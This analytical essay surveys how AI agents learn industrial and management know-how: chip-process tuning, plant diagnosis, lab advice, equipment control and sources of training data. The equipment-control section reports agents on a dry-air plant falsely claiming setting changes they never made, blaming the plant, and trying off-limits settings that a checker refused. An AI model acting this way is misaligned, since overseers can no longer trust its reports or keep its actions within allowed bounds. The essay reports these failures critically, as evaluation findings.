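Agents built on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 didn't know the values of G₀, k₁ or k₂. They usually finished after 10 to 15 experiments, about as many as human researchers report in published work. An earlier machine learning method needed nearly ten times as many, although it also had to tune the pauses between exposures. Some of the agents' quickest results came from starting at 2 seconds. For the fastest processes, this left them little to do except confirm that the settings worked.

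The agents also accepted their results too readily. They reported success in almost every run, but GPT-5's settings for one slow process gave only 86% of the full growth on average. When Yanguas-Gil added a fault that made the layer keep growing, the o3 agent noticed it in 3, 6 and 5 runs out of 10 at three increasing strengths of the fault. It missed the fault when it hadn't tried long enough exposures, even though its instructions had mentioned this possibility and its reasoning about the physics was mostly sound. That looks more like a bad habit than missing knowledge, so practice in other domains might fix it.

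Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *VPEvolve*, gave a language model a harder task, also done in software. Light blurs the patterns it prints on a wafer, so engineers distort the mask to compensate. The recipe for these distortions can run to tens of thousands of lines of rules for particular shapes, and the reasons for the rules are scattered across engineers, code and logs. The model, Qwen3.6-27B, had manuals, tools for inspecting the layout and ten simulated trials for each case. Its weights stayed fixed, but after each trial it wrote notes on what had worked and under what conditions.

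| Method | Average worst error, first layer | Average worst error, second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 18.3 nm | 22.1 nm |
| Bayesian optimisation | 17.9 nm | 21.8 nm |
| VPEvolve without new notes | 8.1 nm | 16.1 nm |
| VPEvolve | 5.4 nm | 15.7 nm |

Bayesian optimisation could adjust only the general settings, while the model could write new rules for particular shapes, so the comparison partly reflects what each was allowed to change. The notes helped on the first layer, but the model achieved most of the improvement without them. Its manuals and tools probably helped more, as did feedback showing the location and direction of each remaining error. The model did not work with real wafers, which are expensive to measure and vary from one to the next.

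Leeftink, Doll and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing*, used real product wafers and an industrial machine, but no language model. Laser dicing cuts a finished wafer into separate chips, and an expert often needs two to four weeks to find good settings for a new product. Their Bayesian optimization algorithm tuned 11 settings, starting with quick microscope measurements. The team began breaking chips to test their strength only after the algorithm had found a promising range of settings.

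The expert's process handled 3.01 wafers an hour, and the algorithm's handled 3.25. After an expert refined the algorithm's process, it handled 4.03. The paper's headline gain of 34% matches the refined version, while the algorithm alone gained 8%. Here the human worked after the algorithm instead of before it, but experts had already decided how much speed, strength and clean edges should count. A technician could run the experiments, so the system saved expert time but still needed experts.

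None of these experiments replaces the human expert with a frontier model on the etching task. Lam Research could run that test with its existing simulator and compare the results with the human scores already available. If the model completed the early stage at as low a cost as the senior engineers, public text would have replaced much of their experience, but if it performed like the junior engineers, that experience would still matter.

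### Reading a working plant

Tuning a recipe is easier to score than diagnosing a defect, because the recipe's result can be measured. *WaferSAGE* (2026) uses synthetic data and reinforcement learning to train a model to explain defect patterns on wafers. The grading guide lists terms that a correct explanation must contain and terms that it must not. A model can learn to name common causes this way, but a plant can confirm an explanation only by repairing the suspected machine and checking that the defects stop.

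Joo and Kim (2026) work at a Korean energy institute, on a plant that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. In *Narrow and Deep*, they gave four open models records from the plant and asked them to interpret readings or explain what had gone wrong. They could check the diagnoses against real incidents. Each task had a plausible wrong answer. In one, two unscheduled stops of the drying unit looked like a fault, but the unit's automatic control had caused them.

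The models avoided the main mistake in about 6% of trials when they saw only raw addresses and numbers, and in 60.5% when they also saw the names and units of the readings. A text of about 45,000 characters on this plant raised this to 80.2%. With only nine tasks, the true gain from the text could be from 3 to 38 percentage points.

The results varied by task. In four tasks, the models always avoided the mistake without the text, so general knowledge was enough. In three tasks where the text contained the answer, success rose by 45 to 70 points with it. In the other two, the text didn't contain the lesson, and success rose by 13 points in one and fell by 3 in the other. The smallest model (9 billion weights) scored higher overall with the text than the largest (about 750 billion) did without it, so greater general ability didn't make up for a fact about the plant that the model hadn't seen.

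This supports Greenblatt's view that a modest amount of local information can be enough, since none of the models needed further training. But the plant's staff had already done the hard part by investigating the incidents and writing down the lessons. When the researchers left the lessons in the operating journal, which the models could search, the models rarely did so. In one set of 80 diagnosis trials, they used the search tool in only four. This failure bears on whether an AI could learn on site, because a new engineer who never opened the logbook would also learn the job slowly.

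### Advising people at the bench

An AI adviser depends on someone else to do the work and report what happened. INFICON's *FabTime Cycle Time Management Newsletter* (2025) advertises AskJen, a language model that answers questions about running chip plants, but the advertisement is not evidence that AskJen makes plants run better. The best evidence on AI advice comes from biology.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. A random half could use the internet and frontier AI models, and the rest could use only the internet. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet-only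 group.

That is weak evidence that AI advice is useless. With only nine successes in total, the result is compatible with AI dividing the success rate by four or multiplying it by 2.6. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and its experiment had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group got further on nearly all the intermediate steps. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

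The cell culture result also suggests that tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words, can be publicly available on video. Experts had expected the task to be difficult without a mentor, because it requires keeping everything sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. More than half of the beginners without AI still succeeded. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model.

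In the DNA assembly task, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. These questions have definite answers, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes. Participants used models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3 for most of the trial, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. The models also received only what beginners typed or photographed, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for analysis. A trained biologist would have asked better questions and recognised more of the bad answers. The trial therefore measures how much mid-2025 models helped beginners, not whether a model could direct skilled staff or run experiments on automated equipment that reports its own results.

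### Operating the equipment

Google's data centres were an early case of AI moving from advice to control. Jim Gao, who led the work and now sells similar systems, describes it in Sequoia Capital's *Phaidra’s Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*. In a pilot announced in 2016, a reinforcement learning system recommended settings for the cooling equipment and people entered them by hand. Gao reports energy savings of about 40%. Some recommendations looked wrong to the operators and to Gao, who had helped design the equipment, but they worked. The operators got tired of checking their e-mail for recommendations every 15 minutes, and Google then let the AI control the equipment directly.

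That system learned from large amounts of data from Google's own plants, so it is not an example of AI working without real-world data from the domain. Language models have now controlled equipment on a small scale without such training. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), an OpenAI model adjusts the power of two small heaters to keep their average temperature steady while something cools one of them. Yanguas-Gil has also connected language model agents to a real deposition machine, where they take a few seconds to choose each experiment.

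Joo and Kim's live tests are closer to industrial work. Agents had to raise the humidity or temperature of the air slightly, and a separate program checked every command before it reached the equipment. The agents reached the target in 12 of 14 runs. In all of these cases, the system got quick, numerical feedback.

| Equipment | What chose the settings | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Google's cooling systems | Reinforcement learning | Energy use and sensor readings |
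| Two small heaters | OpenAI model | Temperature, plus a second agent's check |
| Laser dicing machine | Bayesian optimisation | Microscope measurements, later strength tests |
| Dry-air plant, humidity task | GLM-5.2 or GPT-5.6 Sol | Sensor readings, with the target reached in 15 to 21 minutes |
| Dry-air plant, temperature task | GLM-5.2 | Sensor readings, with the target reached in about an hour |

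The checking program refused 25 of the 61 commands it received. In 15 cases, the agent tried to change a setting that was off limits for that run. This is less alarming given that the researchers hadn't told the agents which setting they could change, and the plant's own guidance recommends adjusting some of the forbidden settings together with the permitted one. Nine other commands would have exceeded the limit on total changes.

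The agents' false reports were more worrying. In at least four runs, an agent claimed to have changed a setting when it hadn't. One agent reported five changes over more than three hours without issuing any commands. When it saw that the setting was still the same, it blamed the plant. Depending on the run, 24% to 68% of GLM-5.2's factual claims had no support in what it had just seen. The share was 4% to 19% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which checked the plant every time before it answered. Using a stronger model, or just having the agent check first, may solve much of this problem.

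These results show why reading, advising and operating need separate tests. A model can explain an old incident correctly and still give a false account of what it did five minutes ago. When a model only advises, its false claim may do no harm if an engineer checks it first. When a model operates equipment, its next decision depends partly on its own earlier reports. This risk remains largely untested even when a model does well in simulation. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) describes a very small language model that learned to tune industrial controllers in simulation. The paper warns that its results don't establish readiness for a plant, where sensors are noisy and equipment has physical limits.

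Joo and Kim's test program restored the old setting after every run. A chip plant can also restore an old recipe, but it can't undo what the changed recipe did to wafers processed in the meantime. If measurements during production missed a bad change at an early step, an advanced plant could make defective chips for more than three months before the first of them reached final testing. An AI in sole charge would have to know which measurements give early warning on that plant's own machines, and the engineers who know this have little reason to publish it.

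## What training data these domains would need, and where it could come from

If the engineers who run a chip plant won't publish what they know, an AI company can buy records of people's work, build tasks for a model to practise on, simulate the work, or put a model into the real job and train it on what happens there.

A useful record of work includes more than the finished product, and ideally shows what the worker saw, what she did, why she did it, and how it turned out. Suppose the pressure in an etching machine starts to drift, and an engineer holds back 25 wafers, replaces a valve she suspects is worn, and then releases the wafers. A complete record would include the pressure readings, her actions and reasons, and how many of the chips passed their final test three months later. For a chief executive who refused to sell a division, it might include everything she had read before deciding,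 her reasons for refusing, and the division's results over the next two years. Most of the data on sale contain only some of these parts.

### Records and expert demonstrations

Mercor, which says it has more than 30,000 experts, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that about 91% came from companies that build general-purpose models. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that sales had reached an annual rate of $3 billion by the end of October. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $20 billion in November.

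*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI"数据工厂"，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors. That comes to about $410 million for the first half of the year. If the average contractor earned $100 an hour, which is only a guess, that money bought about four million hours, or 2,000 working years, across all the professions Mercor covers. Forethought's proposal to record people at work needs about 300 years of experience for each job, so those hours would cover about seven jobs. Recording people doing work they are already paid for would be much cheaper, but their employers would have to agree.

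Rates for some professions are much higher. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports advertisements offering attorneys $400 an hour. At that rate, one demonstration of a seven-hour task, the average length in GDPval, costs $2,800.

In China, one record of a person's actions in software sells for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440), and a work task with every step included can sell for about 10,000 yuan, according to 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). The higher price for tasks with every step suggests that model developers agree with Reed about the value of seeing how people do a task. The founder of a profitable AI application told 硅星人 that he asked a friend at the model developer DeepSeek about technical trends, and the friend suggested he sell his users' data.

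OpenAI and the data company Handshake AI reportedly asked contractors to upload real work from their present or past jobs. *Inside OpenAI's New Experiment* (Abdullahi, 2026) relays this from a January 2026 report in *Wired*, whose reporters had seen internal documents. Each submission pairs a request, such as a manager's instructions, with the document, spreadsheet or code that the contractor produced in response. OpenAI said it wanted to compare its models with people, so the request shows that OpenAI will go to great lengths to get realistic work but isn't evidence that it trains on the files.

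OpenAI told the contractors to remove personal details, confidential data and anything about internal strategy or unreleased products. This protects their employers, but it also removes much of what a model would need to learn about a particular workplace. A process recipe cleaned this way might list the machines but not their settings. Even a cleaned file can breach a contractor's non-disclosure agreement, and an intellectual property lawyer told *Wired* that OpenAI was relying on contractors to judge what was confidential. A request and a finished file also leave out the steps between them and what happened afterwards.

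Expert demonstrations can still help get a model started. Developers told Epoch AI that they want a model to solve a reinforcement learning task at least 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, before they train it on that task. Imitating experts can get a model to that level, as it did in Surge AI's office experiment. A former process engineer could record herself diagnosing invented faults, and a model could learn from her which checks to make first, but she has no right to sell the settings that worked at her old plant. A retired chief executive could explain how he would answer an invented takeover offer, but nobody would find out whether his answer was right.

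Companies that have closed might be a better source in some ways, because their archives are complete and their outcomes are known. According to *Wired*, OpenAI considered buying such data but dropped the idea because it wasn't sure it could remove all the personal information. Code is apparently easier to buy. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) say they believe buyers are acquiring failed start-ups just for their private code (this is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis). A model that learned management from these archives would also be imitating managers whose companies closed, some through bad luck and some through bad decisions. Successful companies have better examples of management, but more reason to keep them private.

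### Built environments

The builder of an environment can invent the documents the model practises on, which partly gets around the secrecy problem. A speaker in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* describes an environment for legal work. Lawyers from large firms write a scenario based on a project they worked on. They then outline the data room, the collection of documents that lawyers examine before a deal, listing each message and file, including file sizes. A language model helps write the contents. The structure of the work comes from real practice, but how realistic the details are depends on the lawyers and the model.

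Mechanize makes software engineering environments, each containing multiple tasks. It says one engineer takes each task from the first idea to submission, usually in about a week. The engineer looks for something that frontier models do badly, such as following the conventions of an existing codebase, and has coding agents write most of the code. A first version of the grader is usually easy to make, but getting it to score fairly takes most of the week.

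Mechanize gives an example of a faulty grader. The model was supposed to push its work to the main branch, meaning the main version of the code. It instead pushed the work to the main branch of a copy it had made of the repository. The grader checked only the original and gave a score of zero. Training on that result would have penalised a model that might have done the work correctly. The engineer therefore has to read many attempts and explain why models fail before submitting the task.

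Prices vary widely. Kourabi and Patel say that a replica of an ordinary website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Epoch AI's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a good replica of a complex product like Slack. Individual tasks usually cost between $200 and $2,000, and a customer who wants exclusive use of an environment pays four or five times as much. Mechanize's job advertisement for a junior software engineer offers $300,000 a year, or $6,250 a week for 48 weeks. That is about three times the top of the usual price range for a task, so Mechanize must either charge well above the usual price or sell each task more than once.

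Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argued that expensive tasks are worth buying because training on them is expensive too. They assumed 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens:

64 × 0.5 × $15 = $480.

A developer that uses the task in five training runs spends $2,400 on computing, so it makes little sense to save a few hundred dollars by buying a worse task. Three people who run Mechanize, which sells such tasks, predicted that developers would be paying a few thousand dollars for each task within about a year. But in a recorded conversation, Mechanize staff say that training uses so many tasks that developers end up buying cheaper ones in bulk, and spend more per item on tests that researchers will read closely.

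Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* uses O*NET, an official US list of 923 occupations and their 18,797 tasks. The table gives an illustrative estimate of the cost of covering the whole economy, under the unrealistic assumption that an engineer could build any of these tasks in a week.

| | One practice task for each O*NET task | A hundred for each |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks | 18,797 | 1.88 million |
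| Engineers' working years | About 390 | About 39,000 |
| Pay at $6,250 a week | $117 million | $11.7 billion |
| Price at $200 to $2,000 a task | $4 million to $38 million | $0.4 billion to $3.8 billion |
| Computing at $2,400 a task | $45 million | $4.5 billion |

One practice task per item is too few. Even a hundred per item would give only about 2,000 per occupation, whereas DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks to train one model, according to Kourabi and Patel. The richest developers could still afford a hundred per item. Epoch AI cites a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

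The more serious problem is the assumption that an engineer could build all of them. O*NET's list for lawyers includes drafting contracts, supervising assistants and presenting evidence in court. Drafting contracts is easy to turn into a practice task, but supervision needs simulated assistants who make believable mistakes, and a court case needs a simulated judge. Much of O*NET's full list is physical work, which would need a different kind of environment. Public tests have the same gaps. Mercor found at least five test questions for only 924 of the 18,797 tasks. However, Mercor sells this kind of material and looked at only 29 tests.

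For a chip plant, an engineer could insert a fault into an invented machine log and check whether the model identifies the right machine. Training on this task would teach the model to read the whole log and check the units before drawing a conclusion. But the grader can only recognise faults that its builder already understands, and engineers most need help with faults nobody has explained. If the builder gets the causes wrong, the model will learn false facts about the machines.

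A builder could fill a mailbox with a company's correspondence and check whether the model notices that two divisions have both counted the same sale. The model's advice on whether to sell one of those divisions is much harder to grade. A rubric can list what a good answer should consider, but a model can mention everything on the list and still recommend the wrong decision.

### Simulators, and practice the model makes for itself

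A simulator calculates the result of whatever the model does, so nobody has to write down the right answer. Lam Research's etching simulator did this for plasma recipes, and Andon Labs' vending simulation does it for a small business. The model can try an unusual approach and get a result, which a fixed list of correct answers doesn't allow.

Running a simulator is cheap, but someone must first calibrate it with real measurements. If calibration took 1,000 real experiments per manufacturing step, at Lam's price of about $1,250 each, it would cost $1.25 million for one step and $625 million for 500. A company building a plant for billions of dollars could perhaps afford that, but an AI company would have to persuade a plant's owner to let it run the experiments. The owner would also have to repeat some of them as the plant's machines aged.

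Patel describes a more speculative possibility, which he calls dreaming. A model would build a simulation of a user's work, something like a video game, then practise in it and update its weights with what it learned. He contrasts this with the command in current coding tools that has a model summarise a long session. Summarising takes little computing, but dreaming would take a huge amount because the model would have to build the simulation and then train on it.

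Patel cites EfficientZero, a system that plays Atari games, as a precedent. After two hours with a new game, it would probably beat a person who had also had two hours. For each step in the real game, Patel says, it played dozens of simulated games internally. It needed about as much real play as a person, or less, but far more practice in total, counting the simulated games.

In two hours of an Atari game, a system makes roughly 100,000 moves and sees the effect of each one almost immediately, so it can quickly discover where its simulation is wrong. The most advanced chips take 100 days or more to make, so a simulation of a whole plant could stay wrong for months. Simulations of single production steps would be corrected much faster. Patel himself points out that the world is much harder to simulate than a game.

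More simulated practice can also make an error worse. Suppose a model tries 100 equally good strategies in a simulator that misjudges each one by a random amount with standard deviation σ. On average, the strategy that looks best will look about 2.5σ better than it is. If the model tries 10,000 strategies, the gap grows to about 3.9σ. The extra practice makes the model's prediction more confident without improving its strategy. The model has to test its choice in the real world, and each test takes as long as the real work.

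Sergey Levine, who studies robot learning at the University of California, Berkeley, argues more broadly in his 2025 essay *Sporks of AGI* that substitutes for real robot data can supplement a robot's own experience but can't replace it. Developers often use simulations or videos of people because real robot data are expensive. These substitutes help only where they match reality closely enough for what a model learns to carry over, and a more capable model can better distinguish the substitutes from reality. Something similar may have happened with Claude Fable 5.2 in the vending simulation.

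His argument fits chip manufacturing fairly well. Simulated practice could teach a model how pressure and temperature affect a typical etching step, and a few real wafers could then correct the details. It would be less useful for learning that a particular machine behaves oddly after cleaning, since nobody could put that into the simulator before discovering it. A company simulator can teach a model to keep enough cash and reorder stock in time. But the simulated customers and rivals are only as realistic as the designer's guesses, and if Reed is right about markets, some of what real ones will do can't be known in advance.

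### Learning on the job

Deployment is the only one of the four sources that can supply both the local facts and the real consequences. Patel thinks developers are discarding their most valuable data, because a model's mistakes in real workplaces become visible only once people use it. He estimates that 30 to 50% of an AI company's computing goes to serving users, and complains that almost none of it improves the model.

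The simplest way for a model to keep what it learns on a job would be to make the session longer, but this would take a lot of memory. By Patel's figures, Llama 3 70B uses 320 kilobytes for each token of context, so a million tokens take up 320 gigabytes. The model's weights, which hold everything it learned from 15 trillion tokens of training text, take up only 140 gigabytes. People often say that a new employee needs six months to become useful. If a job produced a million tokens a week, keeping six months of work in context would take more than 8 terabytes for a single user.

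Newer designs can store less for each token, and Patel doesn't think architecture is the main obstacle. He also doubts a model can get around the problem by writing notes for itself, which he compares to teaching the saxophone by having each beginner play once and leave notes for the next. But a model can pass on some skills through notes, as in the experiment on chip masks by Li and colleagues.

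The alternative is to move what the model has learned from the session into its weights. Patel's main candidate is on-policy self-distillation. At a chip plant, it might work like this:

1. The model spends a week helping engineers with an etching machine. From their corrections it learns that when the pressure drifts, the pump is usually to blame.
2. The developer keeps a copy of the model with the whole week in its context. This copy is the teacher. A second copy, the student, has the same weights but no memory of the week.
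3. The student attempts a problem from the same kind of work and writes its own answer. This is what "on-policy" means.
4. At each token of that answer, the training program calculates which next tokens the student considers likely and which ones the teacher would, given the same problem and the same answer so far.
5. The program adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's, then repeats the process on other problems. Eventually the student can do without the record of the week.

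A common measure of the gap at each token is

D = sum over all possible next tokens v of p_S(v) × ln[p_S(v) / p_T(v)],

where p_S is the student's probability and p_T is the teacher's. Suppose the answer so far is "The most likely cause is the". The student gives "gas" a probability of 0.6, "pump" 0.1 and everything else 0.3. The teacher gives them 0.05, 0.7 and 0.25. Treating everything else as one token, D is about 1.35, so the program makes "pump" more likely and "gas" less so. At most other tokens, the week at the plant makes no difference to the prediction. D is then close to zero, and the weights hardly change.

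The method avoids making the student memorise a transcript of the week, most of which would be useless to an engineer. A known problem is that if the student makes a mistake early in its answer, the teacher has to judge reasoning it would never have followed. Patel mentions a fix in which the teacher rewrites the answer from the mistake onwards.

A bigger problem is that the student can only learn what the teacher learned, including its mistakes. In some of Joo and Kim's sessions, the agents gave false reports. Self-distillation on a session like that could turn a temporary mistake about the plant into a lasting one.

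Patel imagines that by the end of 2027, users will work with an AI for a week and then give it a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and only the approved weeks will be used to train the model. That could work well for video editing, because an employer can watch the result at the end of the week. But a plant manager can't tell that soon whether the week's wafers will make good chips, and a board can't tell whether a new strategy will pay off. Their approval would mostly show that the AI had been convincing. The plant could wait for the final tests, but by then it might be hard to tell which of many changes had helped.

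### Consent, secrecy and forgetting

AI companies currently promise business customers not to train on their data, so a customer would first have to allow it. It may not be clear who can give permission. The record of one defective chip might include the plant's recipe, details that a machine's manufacturer keeps secret, and the chip design of the company that ordered it. A company's e-mail contains messages from suppliers and job applicants who never agreed to their use in training AI.

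Secrecy is an even greater obstacle when a developer wants one model to learn from every company. If a model learned TSMC's methods and Samsung then used it, TSMC would have helped its competitor. TSMC could insist on a private copy that learned only from TSMC. It has several plants, so that copy might still have a lot of data to learn from, but a smaller manufacturer's copy would have much less. What a private copy learned also wouldn't help the developer's other customers. Reed's hope that AI will learn through deployment across the economy therefore depends on companies sharing what makes them competitive, or on a model that can learn enough from one company.

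Companies also have to trust whoever stores the data. 硅星人 reports that a four-terabyte data leak at Mercor led to a class action and caused Meta to suspend its work with Mercor. A leak of a chip plant's data would do far more damage than a leak of a contractor's spreadsheets.

Forgetting is a technical problem and looks easier to solve than the other two. It happens because each update changes weights that the model also uses for other work. In the experiment by Huan and colleagues, imitation caused far more forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Patel expects self-distillation to behave more like reinforcement learning, changing only what the task requires. He cites no test of this over months of real work, when thousands of small updates could add up to a large change. A developer could leave the main model alone and give each customer a small set of extra weights, but then customers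 wouldn't benefit from one another's experience.

### What the spending proves

Developers buy data because it improves their models now. 硅星人 reports that developers have started to calculate the return on the data they buy and to compare training with and without a dataset, and that they have blacklisted suppliers whose data was a mess. So they are unlikely to be buying data only because it is fashionable, but these comparisons don't necessarily show why a dataset helped. Lawyers' work could improve a model only at law, or it could teach the model to read long documents carefully in any field. The spending is therefore consistent with both Patel's view of generalisation and Amodei's.

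People in the industry describe their work in ways that hint that developers buy training tasks both to build abilities that transfer and to fix specific weaknesses. One founder told Epoch AI that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't transfer to other abilities as well, and another interviewee thought demand for them might be shrinking. That suggests buyers care about transfer. Mechanize requires each of its tasks to expose something important that current frontier models can't do, which looks more like fixing specific weaknesses. A developer could easily want both from the same purchase.

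Mercor expects less than a third of its revenue to come from model developers by 2030, and most of the rest to come from AI start-ups and large companies that want help testing and training AI for their own work, according to 茄子. If that happened, it would suggest that frontier models still needed something from each workplace after training on everything the market could offer. But the forecast comes from a company trying to raise money, and customers who pay only for tests may need no new training.

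The market also can't show how useful the missing data would be. Nobody sells a year of TSMC's machine logs or a successful company's complete correspondence, so no developer has been able to compare a model trained on such data with one trained without it.

### The two jobs and the four sources

| Source | Running a chip plant | Running a company |
|---|---|---|
| Records and demonstrations | Can teach how engineers investigate a fault. The most useful settings and logs belong to plants, toolmakers and customers. | Can teach how managers write, budget and negotiate. Private conversations are missing, and archives from closed companies over-represent failure. |
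| Built environments | Can teach careful reading of logs and diagnosis of known faults. The builder has to know the cause in advance. | Can teach office work and the detection of errors in accounts. A rubric can't tell whether a strategy would have worked. |
| Simulators | Can teach single steps with well-understood physics, after calibration on real wafers. They miss the quirks of particular machines. | Can teach control of stock and cash. Simulated customers and rivals do only what the simulator allows. |
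| Deployment | Supplies local facts and real results, within minutes for some measurements and after months for finished chips. The plant has to consent. | Supplies real decisions and their results, but the largest decisions are few and may take years to judge. The company has to consent, and its correspondents may object. |
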